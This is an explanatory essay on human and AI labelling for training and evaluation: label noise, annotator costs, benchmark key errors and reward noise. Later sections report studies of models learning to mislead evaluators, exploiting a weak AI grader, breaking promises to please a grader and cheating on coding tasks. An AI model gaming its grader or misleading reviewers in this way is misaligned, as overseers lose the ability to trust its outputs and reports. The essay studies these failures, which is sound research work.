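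Labeling each photograph repeatedly did not fully make up for label errors either. With all nine labels per photograph, the method had an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.512 for a model trained on the dataset's reference labels. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one can go wrong when annotators make the same mistakes. If most annotators have Paul's habit, the model will learn it too and rate Dina as unreliable.

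None of these studies trained a language model on preference comparisons, so they don't give an exact rule for RLHF. Answers cost little to generate, which favours labelling each item once. But reward models are flexible enough to memorise mistakes, and developers' published agreement rates are compatible with accuracy well below 82.5%. Both favour labelling each item several times. A sensible default is to label most items once and a small random sample several times, because single labels don't show how often annotators agree.

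### Why tests need a different answer

A test has no training step to average out label errors, so a model loses a point when it correctly answers an item whose reference label is wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore treat test sets as a clear case for collecting several labels per item. But the right choice also depends on what the developer wants to learn.

One label per item may be enough to tell which of two models is better on average, because random mistakes in the reference labels narrow the gap between the models without favouring either. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests based on five real datasets, varying the number of labels per item while keeping the total fixed. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, they scored each model by how often its most common response matched the annotators' most common label. The better model came out ahead in 86%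 of tests with one label on each of 2,500 items, but in only 65% with ten labels on each of 250. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with real ratings, where rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

The answer changes if the developer cares about the range of opinion. Suppose that 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model predicts that 90% will. A measure that checks only the majority label counts the model as right. A measure called total variation adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each label, here 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "not toxic", so it records an error of 0.6. Estimating those shares requires many labels on the same item. In simulations based on chatbot safety conversations, telling two models apart took about 1,000 labels with the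 majority measure, which worked best with one label per conversation, and about 500 with total variation, which worked best with 80.

Korn and Welty (2026) describe the same research for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five labels per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. This is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but not for scoring against the majority, where one label per item usually worked best.

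Even when measuring the range of opinion, a developer shouldn't copy the most efficient design. Five hundred labels at 80 per conversation cover only six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model was slightly worse on every item. A real chatbot may handle most topics well and fail badly on one, and six conversations would probably miss that topic. Pandita and colleagues had not collected new labels to check their results because doing so would have exceeded their budget.

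Often the developer wants to know how common a fault is. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, and that ordinary annotators are right 70% of the time whether or not there is one. They will flag 38% of answers (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). A developer that knows their accuracy can work backwards to the true rate:

(0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20

With the $9,000 budget, 9,000 single labels give this estimate a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Nine votes on each of 1,000 answers give 1.7 points, and the expert's 600 labels give 2.2. The least reliable labels therefore produce the most precise estimate, but only if the developer knows exactly how unreliable they are. If the annotators are actually right 68% of the time, the same calculation gives 23%, and buying more labels won't correct the error.

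An average is little help when the developer has to decide about one particular output, such as whether to approve a code change. The developer needs a reliable judgment of that output, so they should pay for more votes or an expert review.

### Spending less for the same quality

The simplest way to save money is to stop collecting votes once the majority is decided. On a panel of nine, that happens when five votes match. If annotators are right 70% of the time, this takes 6.9 votes on average, so at $1 a vote the cost per item falls from $9 to about $6.90 without changing the outcome. The drawback is delay, because annotators have to label the item one after another.

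Another option is adjudication, in which an expert settles only the items that annotators disagree on. Suppose two ordinary annotators label each item, and each is right 70% of the time on every item. They then disagree on 42% of the items. The average cost is $8.30 and the final answers are right 87% of the time, which is worse than nine votes with early stopping.

Adjudication does better when the difficulty is concentrated in some items. Suppose instead that annotators know the answer to 40% of items and guess on the rest, so they are again right 70% of the time. Taking nine votes per item still gives the right answer only 70% of the time, because voting doesn't improve guesses. With adjudication, the expert reviews 30% of the items. If the expert is still right 90% of the time on these harder items, adjudication gets 82% of all items right, at an average cost of $6.50 per item.

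Most of the remaining errors are on items where both annotators guessed wrong and so agreed. The expert never sees these items. If both annotators had Paul's habit, the expert would not see a polished answer with a wrong date either. A developer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of the items the annotators agreed on.

The developer can also choose which items to label again. Sheng and colleagues warn against picking the items with the most evenly split labels, because this ignores how many labels each item has. If annotators are right 60% of the time, a majority of 600 votes to 400 is almost certainly correct, while three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time. A better method estimates how likely the majority is to be wrong, given the number of votes, and also considers how unsure the trained model is about the item. Across the 12 datasets, with 60% accurate labels,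 models trained using this method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, extended this to the choice between relabelling an old item and labelling a new one. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) has a model label the items that people don't. Its experiments treated human labels as always correct, so they probably overstate what human labels add.

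Concentrating on items that a model has low confidence on has two drawbacks. The chosen items no longer represent what users ask, so the developer can't use them to estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes. The model may also be confident but wrong on other items, which nobody will check.

### What a paid label may conceal

These calculations assume that each label reflects the judgment of the person the developer paid for, and that this person took reasonable care. The developer cannot check either assumption from the label or the invoice.

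Time records can understate how long labeling takes and so hide how rushed workers are. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, many of them at Mercor. Almost all the Mercor workers said projects demanded more in less time, for less pay, as they went on. To avoid seeming slow, one worker read instructions with the time-tracking software switched off and kept working unpaid after reaching the time limit. A developer that relied on those records would set the next deadline too short.

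Screening may also reveal less about annotators' skill than it seems to. One worker in the article passed an interview conducted by an AI system, and on a later project she had 45 minutes between the offer and the induction call. Screening tests don't guarantee more consistent labels either, since OpenAI's unscreened InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones did. An annotator's accuracy on realistically difficult items with known answers is better evidence of skill than a CV, a pay rate or an entrance test.

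Annotators may also hand the work to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a detector of machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by the same group estimated the share at about 30%, and found that asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one cut the share by about half. Both studies covered writing tasks done by crowd workers with access to early chatbots. It is unclear how common chatbot use is in 2026 among annotators who compare answers, partly because a click leaves no text to examine.

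Time pressure probably makes annotators more likely to use chatbots for their work. A retail expert in the Chinese article had to write requests that a model would fail, and the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to change her requests, then asked another whether the result sounded machine-written.

When several annotators on a panel copy the same chatbot's verdict, the majority vote becomes less accurate, even if the chatbot is as accurate as the people it replaces. Suppose that nine annotators and the chatbot are each right 70% of the time. If the annotators all judge independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. That falls to 82% if three of them copy the chatbot, and to 75% if four do. Copying also raises agreement between annotators, so the labels look more reliable.

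A chatbot in 2026 may well be more accurate than the annotator, in which case copying its answers could improve the labels. But the developer would be paying human rates for a chatbot's labels. If the chatbot is closely related to the model under review, it may also miss the same errors that model does, and the human annotators were hired to catch those.

Buyers can check whether annotators are copying a chatbot's verdicts by including items that popular chatbots are known to misjudge and careful people usually get right. An annotator who repeatedly makes the chatbots' mistakes on these items is probably using one. Asking the same annotator twice won't expose copying, since the chatbot may give the same verdict both times.

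## What label errors do to a model trained on them

Random label errors mostly increase the number of labels needed to train a model. Systematic errors do more damage because a model trained on annotators' approval can learn to produce outputs that they wrongly approve.

### How reversed labels weaken a preference

Suppose 82% of annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer if nobody slipped, but a share e of all labels comes out reversed, as when Ruth pressed the wrong button. The developer then sees a vote for this answer in two cases: an annotator prefers it and records that correctly, or prefers the other answer and slips. If p is the true preference, the observed preference is

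p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If one label in five is reversed, the 82% preference appears as 69% (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.82). The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers falls from 1.5 to about 0.8, but the Ramaphosa answer still scores higher. In any pair, the preferred answer keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed and every comparison has the same chance of reversal.

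The developer pays for the errors in extra labels. With the same error rate, a 60% preference appears as 56%, so its distance from an even split falls from 10 points to 6. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so it takes (10/6)², or about 2.8 times as many comparisons, to detect the preference equally reliably. For close preferences the factor is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)²:

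| Labels reversed | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

A developer can estimate this factor from the agreement rate, a, without any reference labels. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every comparison, (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1, so the factor is 1/(2a − 1). It is about 2.2 at the 73% agreement typical of OpenAI's early projects and about 3.8 at Anthropic's 63%. At 63% agreement, 10,000 comparisons hold about as much information as 2,600 error-free ones.

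These factors are best cases. If annotators instead know the answer to some comparisons and guess the rest, and the reward model can't distinguish the guesses from the other labels, the factors rise to about 4.7 and 15. If annotators disagree because they want different things, as Dina and the project lead do, the labels aren't reversed and the formula doesn't apply.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

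*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many labels in five public datasets might be wrong. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
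| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |

A flagged label is one that differs from what a model predicted, but it can still be right for several reasons. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but Pan and colleagues work with scores for single answers. If an annotator correctly chose the less bad of two poor answers, the choice looks like a mistake when the other answer isn't shown. Some annotators were also choosing the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, so a polite refusal can be preferred in one part of the data and rejected in another. Labels that reflect unusual opinions are probably flagged too.

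Agreement rates offer a rough check on error rates. If 39% of labels were wrong, independently and at the same rate on every comparison, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate suggests that the true error rate is lower, but doesn't prove it. The sample is small, and annotators who know some answers and guess the rest could agree 61% of the time with 39% of their labels wrong.

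A low share of flags doesn't prove that the labels are good either. A model trained mostly on labels like Paul's will predict his verdicts, so it won't flag them. UltraFeedback's labels come from a single language model, which is likely to be consistent even when it is wrong.

### How much added noise training tolerates

Researchers can measure a model's tolerance for label errors more directly by corrupting a known share of labels they trust. Pan and colleagues did this with the three datasets that had few flags. They reduced each label to "good" or "bad", reversed 20% of the training labels, and tested how well reward models predicted unreversed labels. With standard training, the models explained 9% of the variation in HelpSteer's labels and 64% in PKU-SafeRLHF's.

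Their own method, which sets aside the examples whose labels clash most with those of similar answers, raised these figures to 31% and 77%. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model benefited less. Its share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. The method also depends on wrong labels differing from those of similar answers, so it can catch slips like Ruth's but not a widely shared habit like Paul's.

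Several recent experiments add noise to automatic checks instead of human labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether each answer is right, for example by running code the model wrote on a few tests. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems. They reversed every test result in a group of answers with a set probability, so that passes became failures and vice versa. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems with accurate tests. Without reversals, the model scored 0.890, roughly the share of tests it passed. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of that.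 It was 2 points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. With 20% of groups reversed, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The same factor that weakens a preference explains this tolerance. A reversed group pushes the model as hard in the wrong direction as an intact group pushes it in the right one. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average push is (1 − 2p) times what it would be with no reversals. With 20% of groups reversed, training still moves the model in the right direction, at 60% of the original force.

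Noise that scrambles the ranking within a group seems to do more harm than noise that reverses whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual answers, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups, though the first figure comes from only two training runs. Human mistakes are more like reversed individual answers, since an annotator rarely misjudges a whole group of answers in the same way.

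Their flips were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so a problem whose reward was flipped on one pass usually had a correct reward on the next, whereas a wrong label in a dataset stays wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such lasting errors by training a model on mathematics problems with wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with a clean key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. When half the answers were wrong, five modified training algorithms did not close the gap, even though one was given the exact noise rate.

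Earlier researchers had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of its "incorrect" answers were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking software hadn't recognised a correct answer written in a different format.

A completely wrong answer key lowers performance by only about 10% because a wrong key rarely works like a reversed label. If the key lists 17 and the correct answer is 12, a model gets no reward for answering 12, but it also gets none for most wrong answers. The model learns little from the problem unless it tends to answer 17. In this experiment it often did, because the wrong answers in the key came from an untrained copy of the same model. Training therefore rewarded mistakes the model already tended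 to make, and the model's average reward was about two and a half times as high as with the correct key.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with the database queries that answer them, and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

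*Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines a quantity that helps to predict the effect of any of these errors: J, the share of right answers that a check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For labels reversed at random at rate e, J is 1 − 2e. When J is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. When J is zero, the model learns nothing about which answers are right, and when J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the shift to wrong answers occurred where the theory predicts.

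### Errors that grow during training

A dataset can have a low average error rate and still have a negative J on one type of item. Suppose that nine tenths of the data are ordinary comparisons, and annotators get 10% of them wrong. In the remaining tenth, annotators compare a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, and 60% choose the wrong one. The average error rate is only 15%, but on the second type of item J = 1 − 2e = −0.2, so the reward model learns to score the polished wrong answer higher.

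The chatbot then produces polished mistakes more often, because they score well. If half of the next round's comparisons include one, the same annotators will get 35% of them wrong, even though they are as careful as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited study, seemed to show this happening with human reviewers. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not see the correct answers, and the model's reward did not use them.

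The table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

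Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the extra approvals. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. When the researchers rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

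In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories too short for the model to work out the answers to about 87% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly and can only learn to sound more convincing.

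They fixed these faults for the second story setting in the table and also switched to a newer model that could read the whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluations, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

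The size of Wen and colleagues' effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The experiment still helps show what happens when the source of reward has no access to what makes an answer right, and annotators can end up in nearly the same position. The evaluators had three minutes, but the stories ran to roughly 3,800 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

### A grader that came to accept everything

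Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied the same process using an AI grader, a model that labels answers in place of a person. The models being trained on school mathematics had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The grader received each problem and proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the final answer was right served as the reward. Wang used the correct answers only to check the results.

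These are the results for the smaller model over the first 150 training steps:

| AI grader | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% → 91% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |

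The first column comes from answers the model wrote during training, and the other two from 200 separate problems. The model trained with the weakest Qwen2.5 grader ended up with perfect approval but got 91% of the problems wrong.

The accepted mistakes often looked like good work. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen2.5 grader accepted this answer.

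Wang also repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no grader had produced a gain of more than 4 points at any stage. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero, so its failure to improve with the graders isn't evidence against them. But its accuracy with correct labels was still 32% after 150 steps, so the training recipe alone doesn't explain the fall to 9%.

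This experiment shows why an error rate measured before training doesn't hold afterwards. Wang set each grader's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The weakest Qwen2.5 grader then accepted 45% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.35. *Rate or Fate?* predicts slow but successful learning at that J, but only if the error rates stay fixed. Once the grader was accepting 99% of wrong answers, J could be at most 0.01. The rate rose because the model had moved towards the kinds of wrong answers that the grader accepted, while the grader itself stayed the same.

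Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced their Python tests with AI graders. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the model peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the grader gave it kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, it reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with accurate tests. The smaller grader accepted more than 90% of correct results, so its main fault was approving incorrect ones. Each comparison rests on a single training run.

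In Wang's experiments, too, larger graders from the same family held up better, but training with them did not help as much as training with correct labels. Even the strongest Qwen2.5 grader accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% later, and the larger model gained little accuracy when trained with it.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for large models or human annotators. The model tested could solve only a third of school mathematics problems, so it had little to gain from attempting correct answers. Wang also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which exists partly to limit this kind of exploitation. The graders were frozen, whereas people may begin to notice a trick they see repeatedly.

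### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Training made Wang's models produce more of the answers that the grader scored highly, which didn't require the models to have any representation of a grader. A more capable model could also predict what the grader rewards and choose its answers accordingly, which would let it adapt to a new grader without further training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, for reward-seeking (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model at work, because a model aiming to please its grader and one aiming to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed.

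The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. If the copies then acted differently, the cause was their beliefs about the grader and the leadership, and the direction of the difference showed which of the two they followed.

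In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its programming task without it. The researchers compared versions of o3 from early and late in the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
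| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, and in matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less over training, so the later versions weren't just better at absorbing the documents.

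Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training other models to please one known party, then trying to identify that party. The method mostly worked, though a model meant to favour users sometimes appeared to favour the grader slightly. The trend in o3 also varied across programming tests, with clear increases on some and mixed results on others.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released product. Their training focused on capabilities, and the study doesn't show that human preference labels have the same effect. Still, a good result could mislead a developer that relies on annotators. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. An annotator who saw only those cases would have called it honest, but that judgment would not have been reliable when the model expected a different grader.

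### Which mistakes survive review

This kind of evidence bears on Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on human approval leaves mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers miss. As a simple example, suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A reviewer approves all the correct answers and catches 285 of the wrong ones, or 95%. Training then eliminates every kind of answer the reviewer rejected and leaves the rest in the same proportions. About 2% of the new answers are wrong, down from 30%, but the reviewer will catch none of them. A developer who still assumed a 95% success rate would expect the approved answers to contain almost no mistakes, when they contain all the remaining ones.

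In this example, the reviewer can't see any of the remaining mistakes, yet the chatbot is far better than before. A higher share of invisible mistakes therefore doesn't by itself make AI work less reliable. Reliability falls only if training creates new invisible mistakes faster than it removes visible ones.

The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can more easily learn to give correct answers or answers that only look correct. Wang's smaller model barely improved even with correct labels, but it could easily learn to write solutions that a weak grader accepted. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the model was given the whole story, and its accuracy rose along with the reward. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are hard for the model to do and hard for people to judge.

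Bowkis and colleagues consider one such task, using AI systems to research whether more advanced AI systems are safe. They expect optimisation for approval to combine with other problems in this research. An AI system may make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Ten AI-written papers may also rest on the same assumption, and a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

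One objection is that people also write research to please reviewers, and science has progressed anyway. Bowkis and colleagues reply that AI systems are under more pressure to please reviewers, and that safety research, unlike physics with the aether, can't rely on later experiments to expose its mistakes in time. Their argument is weaker for work such as code, where mistakes often show up in use.

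Developers can also reduce reviewers' blind spots by having an expert carefully check a random sample of approved outputs after each round of training, then teaching annotators about the mistakes the expert finds. At $15 a label, checking 200 approved answers costs $3,000 and measures a 20% error rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If approval keeps rising while the expert finds no fewer errors, the developer should stop training on those labels. The check fails only for mistakes the expert also misses, but those may be the ones that matter on the hardest tasks.

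The paper reports no experiment. It cites examples of bad behaviour under pressure, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. But researchers could count those attempts only because they detected them, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes get past review. Bowkis and colleagues propose two tests that could measure this. In one, non-experts review work that is hard for them to judge but easy for a specialist. In the other, one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

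## Using experts, and what to do when they disagree

When annotators approve work that is well presented but wrong, a developer can hire subject experts. Experts catch errors that ordinary annotators would miss no matter how many checked the work, but they also make mistakes, differ from each other in their professional standards, and seldom know more than one field well.

### What expertise buys

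GPQA, a test from 2023, shows how large the gap between experts and non-experts can be. Its graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry have four options each and were designed so that a web search wouldn't answer them. Experts in the relevant subject get about 65% right and non-experts with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026).

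Guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or pick an option at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. More votes from non-experts would then help little, because voting doesn't improve guesses.

The experts' answers differed from the reference label on 35% of questions. Some of those differences were experts' mistakes, and some may have been mistakes in the label, which another expert wrote. Either way, one expert is an unreliable check on a strong model. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of such questions right, an expert working alone gets 65% right, and their mistakes are independent. When their answers differ, the chatbot is right about 78% of the time. An expert who overruled it each time would make the results worse, so the developer should ask the expert to point to a specific fault in the chatbot's reasoning, which other people can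 then check.

GPQA now has this problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, meaning their scores were too high to tell the models apart.

### How wrong answers got into Humanity's Last Exam

As older tests became too easy, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the labelling company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) by collecting harder questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. They offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. HLE has 2,500 public questions, and leading models scored about 8% at first.

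*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark's questions were selected. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a detailed solution. Several leading models then tried to answer it, and the question advanced only if they failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and in a second round organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

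If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the model check. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never matched a wrong answer. All 3,500 of those attempts would pass and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. This is only an illustration, because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows how a filter for difficulty can turn a small error rate into a large one. The reviewers then had to find these errors in questions that a specialist had written and explained.

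Later audits found that many errors remained in HLE. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, examined 99 HLE questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Because the sample is small, the true rate for questions of this kind could be from about 10% to 25%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole test. Outside specialists reviewed each question, several models made eight attempts at it, and experts at Alibaba, where the researchers work, made the final decision. When a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections. The audit found 668 questions sound, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

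Some of those 1,143 questions had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The models' results allow a better estimate of how many had faults in the wording or answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 points across all the text questions, and by 38 points on those whose wording or answer the auditors had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the total (10/38). The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%.

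The gains in score alone can't prove that the new keys are right, because scores would also rise if the auditors had wrongly changed keys to match the models' answers. However, Zhai and colleagues used those answers only as supporting evidence, and Alibaba's own model gained no more than its rivals did. No model overtook another after the corrections, so the faulty keys mattered less for choosing between models than you might expect from their number.

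### What a wrong key does to a score

The damage is greater when a developer wants to know how good a model is in absolute terms:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of wrong keys) + share of questions where the model matches a wrong key

If 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 88% without matching any wrong keys appears to fail 12% of the questions, but it fails only about 2% of the questions with correct keys. A score above 90% would be a warning sign, because the model must have matched some wrong keys, perhaps by memorising published answers.

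The ceiling for the original HLE was probably lower. On the questions that the auditors changed, models matched the old key 17% to 40% as often as they matched the new one. If a perfect solver did the same, and every other key were right, it would score roughly 78% to 84% on the text questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That figure may cover a different mix of questions, but it is close enough to the ceiling that small differences between the best models may be weak evidence of differences in ability.

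The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, most likely because of the audits. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in October 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, all open-ended, so lucky guesses add little to the score. Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the new answer keys, so some of the model's apparent failures may still be due to errors in the test.

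Other researchers have used only questions that somebody has checked. *ODSA* (2026) drew its sample from the 668 sound questions, and *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) used chemistry and biology questions that the research organisation FutureHouse had compared with published literature. This makes scores more trustworthy, but questions that experts can verify may also be easier than the rest, so a high score on them may not carry over to harder questions.

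A developer with its own test can look for suspect answer keys with less work than auditing every question. GPT-5.2 was often confident in answers that were wrong according to the old keys. On the questions that the auditors changed, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 on a 100-point scale after the corrections. Experts could therefore start with the questions where a strong model's confident answer disagrees with the key, then check a random sample of the others for mistakes that the model and the key share.

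### Professionals judging open-ended work

Unlike HLE's questions, much professional work doesn't have short answers, and there is little published evidence on how much experts agree about it. Bologna, Pan and colleagues counted 14 studies in which experts had judged answers to medical questions, and only four reported how much the experts agreed.

In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to real patients' questions from a health app. Other physicians wrote a third of the answers, and two language models wrote the rest. Three physicians judged each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. The table shows their agreement, measured with the version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

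| Question for the physicians | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Does it address what the patient asked? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can usually check a claim about a dose by reading only the sentence that contains it. Relevance depends on the surrounding sentences too, so an introductory remark may look irrelevant to one physician and necessary to another. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, which may be why agreement about risks was low with both methods.

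The physicians' high agreement on correctness may partly reflect a lack of errors in the sentences they rated. Like AC1, this version of kappa can be high simply because one label dominates. If nearly all the sentences were correct, the physicians could agree closely without showing that they would catch the same mistakes.

Judging a whole answer took about four minutes, and judging six of its sentences took nearly eight. Bologna and colleagues recommend checking only three sentences, which halves the work, because ratings based on three correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. But the three sentences are among the six, so the correlation would be about 0.71 (√(3/6)) even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Three sentences may be enough to compare two chatbots on average, but not to approve a particular answer, because if one of six sentences is dangerous, a random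 three will miss it half the time.

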